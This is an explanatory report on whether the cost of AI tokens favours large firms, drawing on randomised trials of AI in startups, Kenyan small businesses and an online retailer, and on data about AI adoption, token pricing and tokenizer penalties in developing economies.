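Firms that buy AI differ from those that don't, so even a complete record of firms' sales and AI spending would not show whether AI caused their growth. Suppose a region has 100 ambitious bakeries, whose sales grow by 10 percent a year whatever they do, and 100 cautious ones, whose sales grow by 2 percent. If 80 ambitious and 20 cautious bakeries buy an AI tool that does nothing, the buyers' sales grow by 8.4 percent and the others' by 3.6 percent, so the tool seems to add almost five points of growth. If a researcher instead assigns the tool at random, both groups have about the same mix of bakeries and their sales grow by about 6 percent, which correctly shows that the tool has no effect.

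Researchers have run few randomised experiments on whole firms, and in the two main ones the firms got their AI free. These experiments can show what AI does for a firm that has it, but not how much a firm loses because it can't pay for AI.

### Startups with the same access to AI

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning gave 515 startups the same access to AI and varied what the founders learned about using it. The startups were in an online programme at the business school INSEAD. According to Antoine Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, each received about $25,000 in API credits and tools from Google Cloud, OpenAI, Nvidia and Manus AI, along with three hours of technical training a week.

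The only difference between the groups was the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. For 260 startups, it covered ordinary entrepreneurship, such as identifying customers. The other 255 startups studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI. One of those companies had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers, and another had a single product manager releasing new features without an engineering team.

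The table shows how the startups that saw these case studies compared with the others after ten weeks.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 2.7 more (44%) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Share with paying customers | 11 points higher (18%) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | $220,000 less (39.5%) |
| Demand for labour | no change |

Both groups used AI about equally for writing and research. The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy, where a firm has to change how it works to benefit. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that automated everything from classifying documents to pricing its bids without hiring technical staff. Its revenue rose from zero to $40,000 during the programme.

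The gains in revenue were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the typical startup probably gained much less than the headline figure suggests. For example, if nine startups earn $1,000 each and a tenth earns $20,000, their total revenue is $29,000. If only the tenth startup's revenue rises, to $46,000, the total is about 1.9 times as high. The increase in paying customers was more widely shared.

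The case studies made the startups' results more unequal without favouring the early leaders. *The Mapping Problem*, a newsletter post by thinkingaides about the paper, reports that startups with more early success did not gain more from the case studies, and neither did those with technical founders. The effect on winning paying customers was strongest among startups that did not yet have any.

The researchers also estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26 percent. Compounded over 2.7 additional uses, that gives 1.9 times the revenue, the same as the overall effect. The estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by leading founders to new uses for AI, but a founder who spends an hour a week studying successful companies may also learn about pricing or sales.

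The measurements also have limits. Founders reported their own uses of AI, although reviewers checked the reports and removed duplicates. The drop in outside capital was in the amount founders hoped to raise, not the amount they raised. The researchers counted completed tasks but did not measure how well the startups did them.

Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered three main outcomes for *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* before the experiment: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the startup was still operating six months after the programme. Revenue and capital were secondary outcomes. Survival matters most for consolidation, but the paper came out in March 2026, before the six months had passed, so it could not report six-month survival.

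### What equal credits can and cannot show

Because the two groups had the same credits, tools and technical training, the gap in revenue must come from the workshops. This is strong evidence that firms with identical AI budgets can get very different results, and that an hour a week of examples can be enough to make the difference. Some of the fixed cost of adoption may therefore be knowledge that many firms can share at little expense.

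But the experiment does not show that money is unimportant, because every startup received credits. Tokens were practically free for these founders. At the median spending in Ramp's data, $16.32 per employee a month, a five-person startup would take about 25 years to spend $25,000.

The startups with case studies probably used more tokens, since they found more uses for AI. A founder who saw the same case studies but had no credits would have had to pay for those uses. The case studies might then have helped much less, or founders might have managed well enough with a $20 subscription. To find out, the researchers would have needed two more groups without credits, one with the case studies and one without.

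The experiment also does not show whether the startups' extra customers came from other firms. The startups were from many countries and industries, so they mostly did not compete with each other.

### A free adviser for small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave AI to much smaller firms. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to $340 near the top. The median owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

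Half of the owners got free, unlimited use of an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when the trial began in May 2023. The researchers instructed it to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions suited to local conditions, such as a loan from family rather than venture capital. The other owners got a standard business guide.

The researchers surveyed the owners four times over the next two months and combined their revenue and profits into one index. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on the index. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16.

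The average combined opposite effects on stronger and weaker businesses. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained over 15 percent. The harm is better established than the benefit. In the 2024 working paper, the margin of error ran from −0.15 to −0.03 for weaker businesses and from −0.02 to 0.38 for stronger ones, which just included zero. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

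In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers thought weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. In the published paper, they found instead that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice but acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions such as cutting prices and advertising more, while stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business. One car wash owner, for instance, began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

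A price cut can easily hurt a small business. Suppose a food stall sells 100 meals a day for 200 shillings each, and each meal costs 150 shillings to make. The stall earns 5,000 shillings a day. If the owner lowers the price by 10 percent, the profit per meal falls from 50 to 30 shillings, and it must sell 167 meals a day to earn as much as before.

If effects like those in Kenya occurred among direct competitors, they would concentrate the market. If five shops each sell $1,500 a month and five others each sell $500, the HHI is 1,250. If the stronger shops' sales then rise by 15 percent and the weaker shops' fall by 10 percent, the HHI rises to 1,344. Token prices would not cause that increase, because the adviser was free to the owners and cost the researchers only a few dollars per person.

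GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and a newer adviser that could read a shop's accounts might give fewer generic suggestions. Researchers have registered several later trials on similar questions, though none appears to have published results yet:

- *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* gives half of a group of entrepreneurs in Kampala a customised language model to help with marketing decisions.
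- Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, test whether a short online course leads very small businesses in Chile to adopt AI and perform better.
- *The Effect of Beliefs on Generative-AI Adoption by Entrepreneurs*, also set in Chile, varies what business owners learn about AI's usefulness as a consultant or a content creator.
- Pereira-Lopez (2025), in *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs*, registered a trial of AI workshops for 168 small firms in the Czech Republic.

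### Seven experiments at an online retailer

A large company can test AI on its own customers. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied an online marketplace where mostly small businesses sell to hundreds of millions of buyers in more than 100 countries. One of the researchers worked for the company and two were its consultants. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the company added generative AI to seven parts of its business and tested each change on a random selection of customers or products. The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the seven.

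| Use of AI | What it was compared with | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Message saying no help was available | +16.3% |
| Rewriting customers' searches | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | +2.1% |
| Personalised phone notifications | Notifications written by staff | +1.6% (not significant) |
| Titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (not significant) |

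For the other two, the company reported that AI won 15 percent more disputes over refunds claimed through customers' banks, and that live translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2 percent.

How much AI helped depended on what the company already had. The chatbot did about as well as human staff, so its 16.3 percent gain came from offering help where there had been none. Customers served by both the chatbot and human agents spent 11.5 percent more than those served by humans alone, though this result is only marginally significant. In an English-language test, AI raised sales by 6.5 percent for products that had little or no description and had no significant effect on the rest. These results suggest that a small shop without customer service or good product descriptions could gain more, in percentage terms, than a large company that already has both.

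The evidence on the sellers themselves is weaker. In the three experiments with enough independent sellers, the estimated gains were often larger for smaller and newer sellers, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the largest percentage gains among the smallest firms on a Chinese platform that built AI into its sellers' software, but it was not a randomised experiment.

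In both cases, the platform paid to develop the AI and spread the cost over all its sellers. This could spare small firms that sell through the platform most of the fixed cost of adoption.

Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the uses together add about $5 a year in sales per customer. This estimate is probably too high for the platform as a whole. More than half of the $5 comes from the search tool, which the company tested only in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, languages it had served poorly. The estimate also assumes that every customer asks the chatbot for help every two months, but the experiment included only people who had asked for help.

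Even a smaller sales gain per customer would favour a large retailer that builds its own AI. At $5 per customer, a company with 200 million customers would gain $1 billion a year in sales, and an independent online shop with 20,000 customers would gain $100,000. If each keeps a tenth of that as profit, the large company has $100 million a year to pay for four AI systems and the shop has $10,000.

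The experiments cannot show whether the extra sales came from competitors or from growth in the market, because the researchers saw only what customers spent on the platform. A customer who bought a lamp because the chatbot answered a question might otherwise have bought one from another retailer, or not at all. The researchers note that rivals may adopt AI too, in which case competition could wipe out some of the gains.

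### Why helping weaker workers need not help weaker firms

Most AI experiments study workers rather than firms, and they often find that the least skilled gain the most. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals. Those who could use ChatGPT took 40 percent less time and produced work of 18 percent higher quality, and weaker writers benefited most.

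In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment on customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, agents with an AI assistant worked faster and got better ratings from customers. The gap in ratings between stronger and weaker agents shrank here too. The assistant disrupted the way some of the best agents worked. Customers were just as likely to get in touch again, so the better ratings did not mean that agents solved more problems.

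AI can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers and still widen the gap between firms if only some firms have it. Suppose two call centres each employ five strong agents, who handle 30 calls a day, and five weak ones, who handle 20, so each centre handles 250. One centre then buys an AI assistant that raises its weak agents to 26 calls and does nothing for the strong ones. The gap between its strong and weak agents falls from ten calls to four, but the centre now handles 280 calls a day, 30 more than the other.

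If both centres buy the assistant, they each handle 280 calls and remain equal. The gap between firms narrows only if the weaker firm has the weaker staff. Suppose one centre employs ten strong agents and handles 300 calls, and the other employs ten weak ones and handles 200. With the same assistant, the second centre rises to 260 and closes more than half the gap. If the larger company employs more beginners, perhaps because it can train them, it gains more from the assistant.

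A worker's gain from AI may also fail to increase the firm's sales. If an accounting firm's junior staff prepare tax returns 40 percent faster but one partner still checks each return at the old speed, the firm files no more returns. The startups in *Mapping AI into Production* learned to look for bottlenecks like this. The Kenyan owners faced another obstacle. AI can directly improve a weak writer's memo, but deciding what to do with a struggling business is a much less defined task, and a weak manager still has to choose which advice to follow.

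### Trials that pay for a firm's AI

No published experiment appears to have varied how much firms can spend on tokens. The closest is a British trial that Aristidou registered in *AI Adoption* (2025). Small and medium-sized firms attended a half-day workshop in December 2025. About 50 were then to receive a year's free access to professional AI tools, about 50 were to receive the same access plus nine months of free consulting, and about 200 were to receive nothing more. The trial is due to end in December 2027, and the researchers plan to measure how widely the firms use AI, along with their revenue, new products and number of employees.

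This trial can test whether free subscriptions lead firms to use more AI, and whether consulting adds anything. It is too small to detect a modest effect on sales. With the usual standards for statistical tests, the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. For 50 firms with free tools and 200 without, that is 0.44. The largest effect in Kenya was 0.19. Data on firms' earlier sales would improve the test, but probably not enough. The trial also says little about heavy use of agents, since a subscription that costs around $20 per employee a month is already within reach of most firms.

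To test whether token costs consolidate a market, a trial would have to vary the size of firms' AI budgets. For example, it could randomly assign firms of similar size a budget of $0, $20, $200 or $2,000 per employee per month. If sales rise with budgets up to $200 and then level off, small firms need only a modest budget to keep up. If sales keep rising with budgets up to $2,000, firms with more money have a lasting advantage.

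Half the firms at each budget level should also see case studies like those in the startup experiment. Suppose a $200 budget alone raises sales by 2 percent, case studies alone by 3 percent, and the two together by 15 percent. A token subsidy would then be mostly wasted on firms that do not know how to use the tokens.

The trial would also need a group that receives cash. A firm that already spends $300 a month on AI and gets $300 in credits can use them for its AI bill and spend the $300 it saves on rent. Any growth that followed would come from having more money. Comparing credits with an equal amount of cash would separate the effect of more AI from the effect of more money.

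To learn whether firms that use AI take customers from other firms, researchers would have to randomise whole markets as well as firms. Suppose half of a town's accountants get a budget for AI, their sales rise by 5 percent, and the other accountants' sales fall by 5 percent. Comparing the two groups would show a gain of about 10 percent, although the town's total sales of accounting had not changed. If some towns had no subsidised accountants, some had a few and some had many, researchers could see how much unsubsidised firms lose as more of their competitors get AI. They would need to follow the firms for at least two years, using tax records and business registers to identify those that closed or were sold.

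To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, such a trial would need about 1,600 firms in each group, or perhaps 800 if data on earlier sales removed half of the random variation. Giving 800 firms with ten employees each $200 of tokens per employee a month for two years would cost $38.4 million at API prices. If serving a token costs a quarter of its price, as SemiAnalysis estimated, an AI developer could provide the same tokens for $9.6 million.

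## Firms in developing economies

AI developers generally charge the same dollar price for tokens everywhere. A budget of $200 per employee per month is modest for a software company in California but more than many owners in the Kenyan experiment earned in a month. If firms in poorer countries can't justify the price, they may lose customers to foreign competitors or to the few large local firms that can.

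### One dollar price and two wages

Suppose an agent uses $5 of tokens on a task and saves an hour of an employee's time. If that hour costs the firm $40, the firm gains $35. If the hour costs $3, the firm loses $2 and should leave the task to the employee. If the tokens cost $0.50, using the agent saves money at either wage. A $20 monthly seat costs as much as half an hour of work at the higher wage and nearly seven hours at the lower.

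Two firms facing the same token prices can also buy different models because their wages differ. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.50 in tokens and saves 45 minutes on an hour-long task, while a frontier model costs $5 and saves the full hour. At a wage of $40 an hour, the cheap model gains the firm $29.50 and the frontier model gains it $35, so the firm buys the frontier model. At $3 an hour, the cheap model gains $1.75 and the frontier model loses $2. The low-wage firm is better off buying the cheap model, but its staff then save less time than those of its high-wage foreign competitors.

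Falling token prices narrow this difference, but with a delay. A task that uses $40 of tokens just breaks even at the higher wage, but at the lower wage it breaks even only when those tokens cost $3. The OECD's index of token prices at a fixed level of quality has roughly halved each year. At that rate, the price takes about 3.7 years to fall far enough, and by then firms in the richer country will have moved on to better models.

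When a firm cannot hire the skill it needs locally, the price of AI should be compared with the firm's other options rather than with the local wage. A furniture exporter in a small town may have no contract lawyer nearby, so without AI it may have to pay a foreign adviser $100 an hour or go without advice. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) makes this argument for AI in poorer countries, where professional skills are scarcest. For that kind of work, $5 of tokens can be cheap even where wages are very low.

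### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people in each of 147 economies who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts from anonymised records of the use of its own products and adjusts them for differences in access to devices and in mobile use (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). The estimated share correlates strongly with GDP.

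The table's 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), its early 2026 figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and its latest figures from *微软报告* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Microsoft uses "Global North" and "Global South" for broadly richer and poorer economies.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
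| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South widened by almost three percentage points in about a year, though use grew by roughly a quarter in both. At its recent pace of about three points a year, the South would take around four years to reach the North's current rate.

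These averages hide large differences between poorer countries. Microsoft's estimates of AI use for early 2026 are 23.1 percent in South Africa, 14.8 percent in Egypt and 10.1 percent in Nigeria, iAfrica reports. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, the gap with rich countries widens sharply where GDP per person is below $20,000.

The differences between countries are larger for single products. The World Bank used website traffic to estimate that nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT by April 2025. Among middle-income countries, the share was 5.8 percent in the richer group and 4.7 percent in the poorer one, and in low-income countries it was only 0.7 percent. Internet users in high-income countries were therefore 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, but the share of jobs that AI could help with was only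 three times as high. Differences in jobs therefore explain only part of the gap. The traffic data badly undercount China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure, and they may count people with several devices more than once, which would inflate the high-income figure.

Anthropic measures how much people use Claude rather than how many use it. Its index is

index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age population

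so a country with exactly its proportional share scores 1. In the 2025 data, Appel and colleagues found scores of 4.57 for Singapore, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. A working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 17 times as much as one in India. The index covers conversations on the free and Pro plans, so it says little about companies. Claude is also one product among several, and a low score may mean that people prefer another.

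Over half of Claude use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. This is consistent with AI reaching India's software industry, whose customers are often abroad, before its shops and offices.

Surveys of workers can instead show more AI use in developing economies than in rich ones. The Nation's *India tops global AI use as adoption surges across workforce* (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 92 percent of Indian workers and 72 percent of South African workers used AI regularly, against 64 percent in the United States. Microsoft's estimate for South Africa is less than a third of the survey's figure. The survey probably reached mostly office workers with good internet access, who are a small minority of the workforce in India and South Africa.

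### How many firms use AI

The best data on firms come from a World Bank survey of about 3,800 businesses in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, with 392 American firms for comparison. All were formally registered and had at least five workers. The table shows the share using AI chatbots and the share using AI agents or AI that automates a process.

| | United States | Six developing countries |
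|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| Chatbots, 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
| Agents or automation, 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| Agents or automation, 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

Small firms in the six countries are not far behind small American ones in using AI. The gap is widest for larger firms, especially in the use of agents, and agents also have the highest token bills. An American firm with at least 20 workers is three times as likely to use agents or automation as a similar firm in the six countries.

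The gap in AI use between large and small firms is smaller in the six countries than in the United States. Larger firms there are 1.6 times as likely as small ones to use a chatbot, compared with 2.1 times in the United States. For agents and automation, the ratios are 1.75 and 3. In most of these markets, large firms have not yet built the lead in adoption that large American firms have, though they may still do so. In the model by Firooz and colleagues, concentration rises while large firms are taking up AI, but the 15 percent turning point comes from American data and may not apply in Nigeria.

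The survey leaves out most businesses. According to the World Bank, almost 90 percent of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. The World Bank also classes none of the six countries as low-income, so AI use among all firms in poor countries is probably much lower than the table suggests. In Nigeria, however, 21 percent of the surveyed firms that kept their records mainly by hand had adopted some form of AI, mostly chatbots they could open on a phone.

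The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) reports that 23.4 percent of formal firms in India, which has the largest sample, use AI, compared with 42.7 percent in the United States. The gap is wider for more advanced uses.

### Knowledge, cost and management

In the six countries, the World Bank asked firms that don't use AI for their main reason for not using it, and asked firms that do use it what kept them from using it more. Lack of knowledge and high cost were the main answers. Firms could also choose a shortage of skilled workers, worries about privacy, regulations, lack of data or disappointing experience.

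Cost therefore matters more here than it seemed to in the British government survey, where it ranked below lack of need and lack of skills. But "too expensive" may cover equipment and training as well as the AI itself. Each firm could give only one reason, so an owner who reported knowing little about AI could not also report that it was too expensive.

The traits of firms that use AI suggest that money is not the main obstacle to adoption. Firms with above-median management practices were about 17 percentage points more likely to have adopted AI than other firms in the same country and sector. Exporters, more productive firms and firms that had recently introduced new products were also more likely to use it. The World Bank also checked whether having a bank account or a loan mattered, and does not list either among the traits that predict adoption. These are correlations, and a well-managed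 firm may also find it easier to pay for AI.

### Power and connections

About half of firms in South Asia and in Latin America and the Caribbean report power cuts, as do about three-quarters in sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank reports that internet speeds are below 25 megabits per second in low-income and lower-middle-income countries and above 300 in high-income ones.

Connection speed matters less for text than these figures suggest. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 4 megabytes, which a 25-megabit-per-second connection can carry in under two seconds. An agent that rereads its record 30 times in one job also sends about a million tokens. Slow connections are a bigger obstacle to uses involving video, large images or live speech.

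Internet access is a heavier financial burden in low-income countries. A fixed broadband subscription with 5 gigabytes of data costs 29 percent of average monthly income there, about 30 times the share in high-income countries. A typical smartphone costs about 60 percent of a month's income, compared with 4 percent in high-income countries. About 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are still offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*.

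Unreliable power also adds to the fixed cost of adoption. Suppose a firm that depends on an AI system needs a backup battery and a second internet connection, which together cost $200 a month. That is $40 per employee in a firm of five, twice the price of a seat, and $2 per employee in a firm of 100. The large firm may already own a generator, which would lower its extra cost further. Cheaper tokens would not reduce this difference.

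### Paying in a foreign currency

The World Bank warns that firms in developing countries may struggle to get foreign currency or use credit cards to buy tokens, and that leading firms can often work around these barriers while smaller ones cannot. It does not estimate how many firms this affects.

Exchange rates can also cancel a price cut. If a currency loses a third of its value against the dollar, tokens cost 50 percent more in local money, and a developer would have to cut its dollar price by a third to keep the local price unchanged. A call centre that earns dollars from American clients is protected because its income rises with its bill, unlike a pharmacy that sells only to its neighbours.

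Governments can remove some of these barriers. Tunisia's Startup Act gives approved start-ups easier access to foreign exchange, along with tax exemptions and simpler customs procedures. Those start-ups were 18 percentage points more likely to survive than firms that did not qualify. Easier access to foreign exchange may have contributed little to this difference, since the tax exemptions alone would help a young firm stay open.

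### Languages that need more tokens

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens for a model, using a fixed list of character sequences. Developers usually build that list from mostly English text, so a common English word is often one token while a Hindi word may break into several. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on taxing tokens, that the token count for the same sentence depends on both the language and the tokenizer. A firm that pays by the token can therefore pay more to process a message in its own language than the same message in English.

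Jasani, in Asia Times, puts the token penalty for languages that do not use the Latin alphabet at two to six times, but he cites no measurement. That range fits older models better than newer ones. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for the same short greeting in 20 languages, using its old and new tokenizers.

| Language | Older tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer | Penalty against English, older | Penalty against English, GPT-4o |
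|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | – | – |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 | 2.0 times | 1.1 times |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4 times | 1.4 times |

The test covers only one greeting, in languages that OpenAI chose, and none of them is from sub-Saharan Africa. Languages with few speakers online may still need many more tokens for the same text, and other developers' tokenizers may do better or worse.

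In the two-wage example, the cheap task uses $0.50 of tokens in English and saves an hour worth $3. In Gujarati it would cost about $2.70 with the old penalty, which nearly cancels the gain, and about $0.70 with the newer one, which leaves most of it. The penalty also uses up the allowance on a flat-rate plan sooner and reduces how much text fits into a single request.

The quality of a model's answers in a language probably matters more than the token count. Microsoft found that countries where most people speak languages with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less than others with similar income and internet access. Microsoft also attributes part of the rise in AI use in Asia in early 2026 to better performance in Asian languages. South Korea, Thailand and Japan had the largest gains.

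### Free tiers, local plans and open models

Most of the major chatbots have a free version, which a small firm can use for letters, translations and advice. Free versions have tighter limits than paid plans and may switch users to a weaker model. Sellers have also introduced cheaper plans for particular countries. In August 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India at 399 rupees a month, a little under $5. For an employee earning $3 an hour, that is less than two hours' pay, compared with nearly seven for a $20 plan. These cheaper plans are for individuals, though, and a firm that wants to connect AI to its own software still pays API prices in dollars.

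Firms can also get AI through apps they already use. More than three-quarters of the firms the World Bank surveyed in the six countries use business messaging apps, social media and standard office software. Meta has put an AI assistant into WhatsApp, and Google and Microsoft have built AI into their search and office programs. A shopkeeper can use these without a card, a contract or a dollar account.

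Firms can also use open models (also called open-weight models), which hosts sell for about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones. If a closed model uses $5 of tokens on a task that saves an hour of work, an open one would use about $0.50, so it would save money for a firm that pays workers $3 an hour.

It rarely makes sense for a small firm to run an open model itself. If it rents a suitable server at $2 an hour, it pays about $1,460 a month. If a host sells the same model at $0.20 per million tokens, the firm would need to use 7.3 billion tokens a month to break even. Irwin and colleagues add that poorer countries mostly have to rent computing power from richer ones, so even an open model may leave a firm with a bill in dollars.

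Cheap open models may also become harder to find. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. Firms could keep using existing open models, but those would fall further behind the most advanced models each year.

### The comparison with prepaid airtime

In *Is Compute the New Airtime?*, Jonathan Donner of Caribou, a consultancy on digital technology in developing countries, compares paying for AI with paying for mobile phone use. He recalls that people with prepaid phones "dip and sip" rather than browse freely, always aware of their remaining balance. He expects many users in poorer countries to ration AI in the same way, and says he would use it much less himself without a subscription.

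Rationing AI use discourages firms from experimenting. A subscriber who has not reached the limit can let an agent attempt a doubtful task at no extra charge, as Qureshi argues about American start-ups. An owner who buys tokens a dollar at a time will attempt only what is likely to work, and may never find the uses that would save the most. Donner argues by analogy and does not measure how firms behave when they pay this way. He also suggests that sellers may offer very small prepaid bundles, as phone companies do. These would make AI available to firms that can't commit to a monthly plan, but owners would still count the tokens they use.

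Donner's point about competition concerns software makers. Google and Meta can offer AI free because they own both the model and the app. A small software maker has to buy tokens from a supplier for every customer who uses its product.

Suppose a company in Nairobi sells a bookkeeping app to shops for $2 a month, and each shop makes 300 AI requests a month with 2,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. At list price, Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost the company about 11 cents a month per shop, or 5 percent of its revenue, while Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $8.40, more than four times what the shop pays. The company can therefore afford a small model but not a frontier one. Even with the small model, a messaging platform could undercut the company by adding free bookkeeping for the shops it already reaches.

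The World Bank classified about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries and found that 72 percent adapt existing technology into products for other businesses, while fewer than 1 percent try to advance AI. Free AI from a global platform would help the shops that use it but hurt the local firms that sell them AI products.

### Whether foreign firms would gain customers

In the earlier example, an hour of work costs a firm in a rich country $40 and one in a poor country $3. If an agent can do the work for $5, the rich-country firm's disadvantage shrinks from $37 to $2, and at $0.50 it disappears. A translation agency in Manila that won its customers on price could then no longer undercut its American rivals. This is the strongest reason to expect rich-country firms to gain, but it assumes that the agent does all the work. If a job takes two hours and the agent can do only one of them for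 $0.50, the American firm's cost falls from $80 to $40.50 and the Manila agency's from $6 to $3.50. The gap halves from $74 to $37, but the agency is still far cheaper.

So far, the evidence from South Asia does not show foreign firms taking this work. The World Bank found that business links between South Asian suppliers and American customers grew faster after the release of ChatGPT where both were in sectors more exposed to AI. In a presentation, the World Bank (2026) also reported that South Asia's outsourcing industry adopted AI rapidly while its exports surged and younger workers with fairly high skills lost jobs. These findings do not establish that AI caused the extra exports, and the World Bank cites other studies that found no effect on offshoring or a negative one.

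Multinationals in developing countries are more likely to use AI than domestic firms, and they pass it on to their subsidiaries. A subsidiary can use its parent's enterprise contract and easily pay in dollars. That could help a foreign supermarket chain or bank take customers from local ones, but the World Bank does not report whether it has.

### Large local firms, or nobody

The evidence that large domestic firms would gain is a little stronger. The World Bank cites Chinese studies in which AI raised productivity more at large firms and at firms that were already more productive. The pattern was similar among tiny businesses in the Kenya experiment, where AI advice hurt the weaker ones. Large firms can also spread the cost of backup power, staff training and foreign payments over more sales, as the earlier calculations showed.

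Large firms often hold more data too. Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, used AI on records of mobile payments and airtime purchases to offer credit to 18 million people who had no bank account, according to the World Bank. In Brazil, the online bank Nubank's AI model cut lending risk by an estimated 70 percent among the same group of borrowers. A small lender without comparable records would probably lose its best customers to a rival that has them. Small firms in other trades could benefit, because an owner without a credit history might get a loan for the first time.

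These examples concern productivity, reach and risk, not market share, so it remains a conjecture that they will lead to consolidation. Jasani's claim in Asia Times that a start-up in Jakarta or Lagos faces AI costs several times its whole payroll is also a conjecture. At his figure of $4,000 a month in tokens per developer, it would hold for a team whose developers each earn $1,000 a month. But a premium Claude Team seat costs $100 a month with annual billing, a tenth of that wage, and Willison's records suggest that subscriptions can cover fairly heavy use. The claim therefore depends on the start-up being unable to use such plans, perhaps because its product runs on tokens.

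In many markets, AI may not shift customers between firms for some time. Most small businesses in poor countries are in farming, retail and hospitality, and a food stall's customers choose it for its location, prices and cooking. If the owner's time costs little and the stall keeps no records, there are few tasks for AI to take over. Other advantages, such as political connections, may also matter more than technology. The World Bank notes that politically connected firms tend to survive, and that industries with more of them grow more slowly.

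Even a large shift in sales from small shops to a chain would be easy to miss in the usual statistics. Suppose a supermarket chain has 5 percent of a country's grocery sales and 9,500 shops have 0.01 percent each, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is about 26. If the chain uses AI to plan its stock and doubles its share, and 500 shops close, the HHI rises only to about 101, far below the 1,000 at which a market counts as moderately concentrated. Researchers would have to count closures to see this consolidation, and many of the closed shops would never have appeared in a business register.
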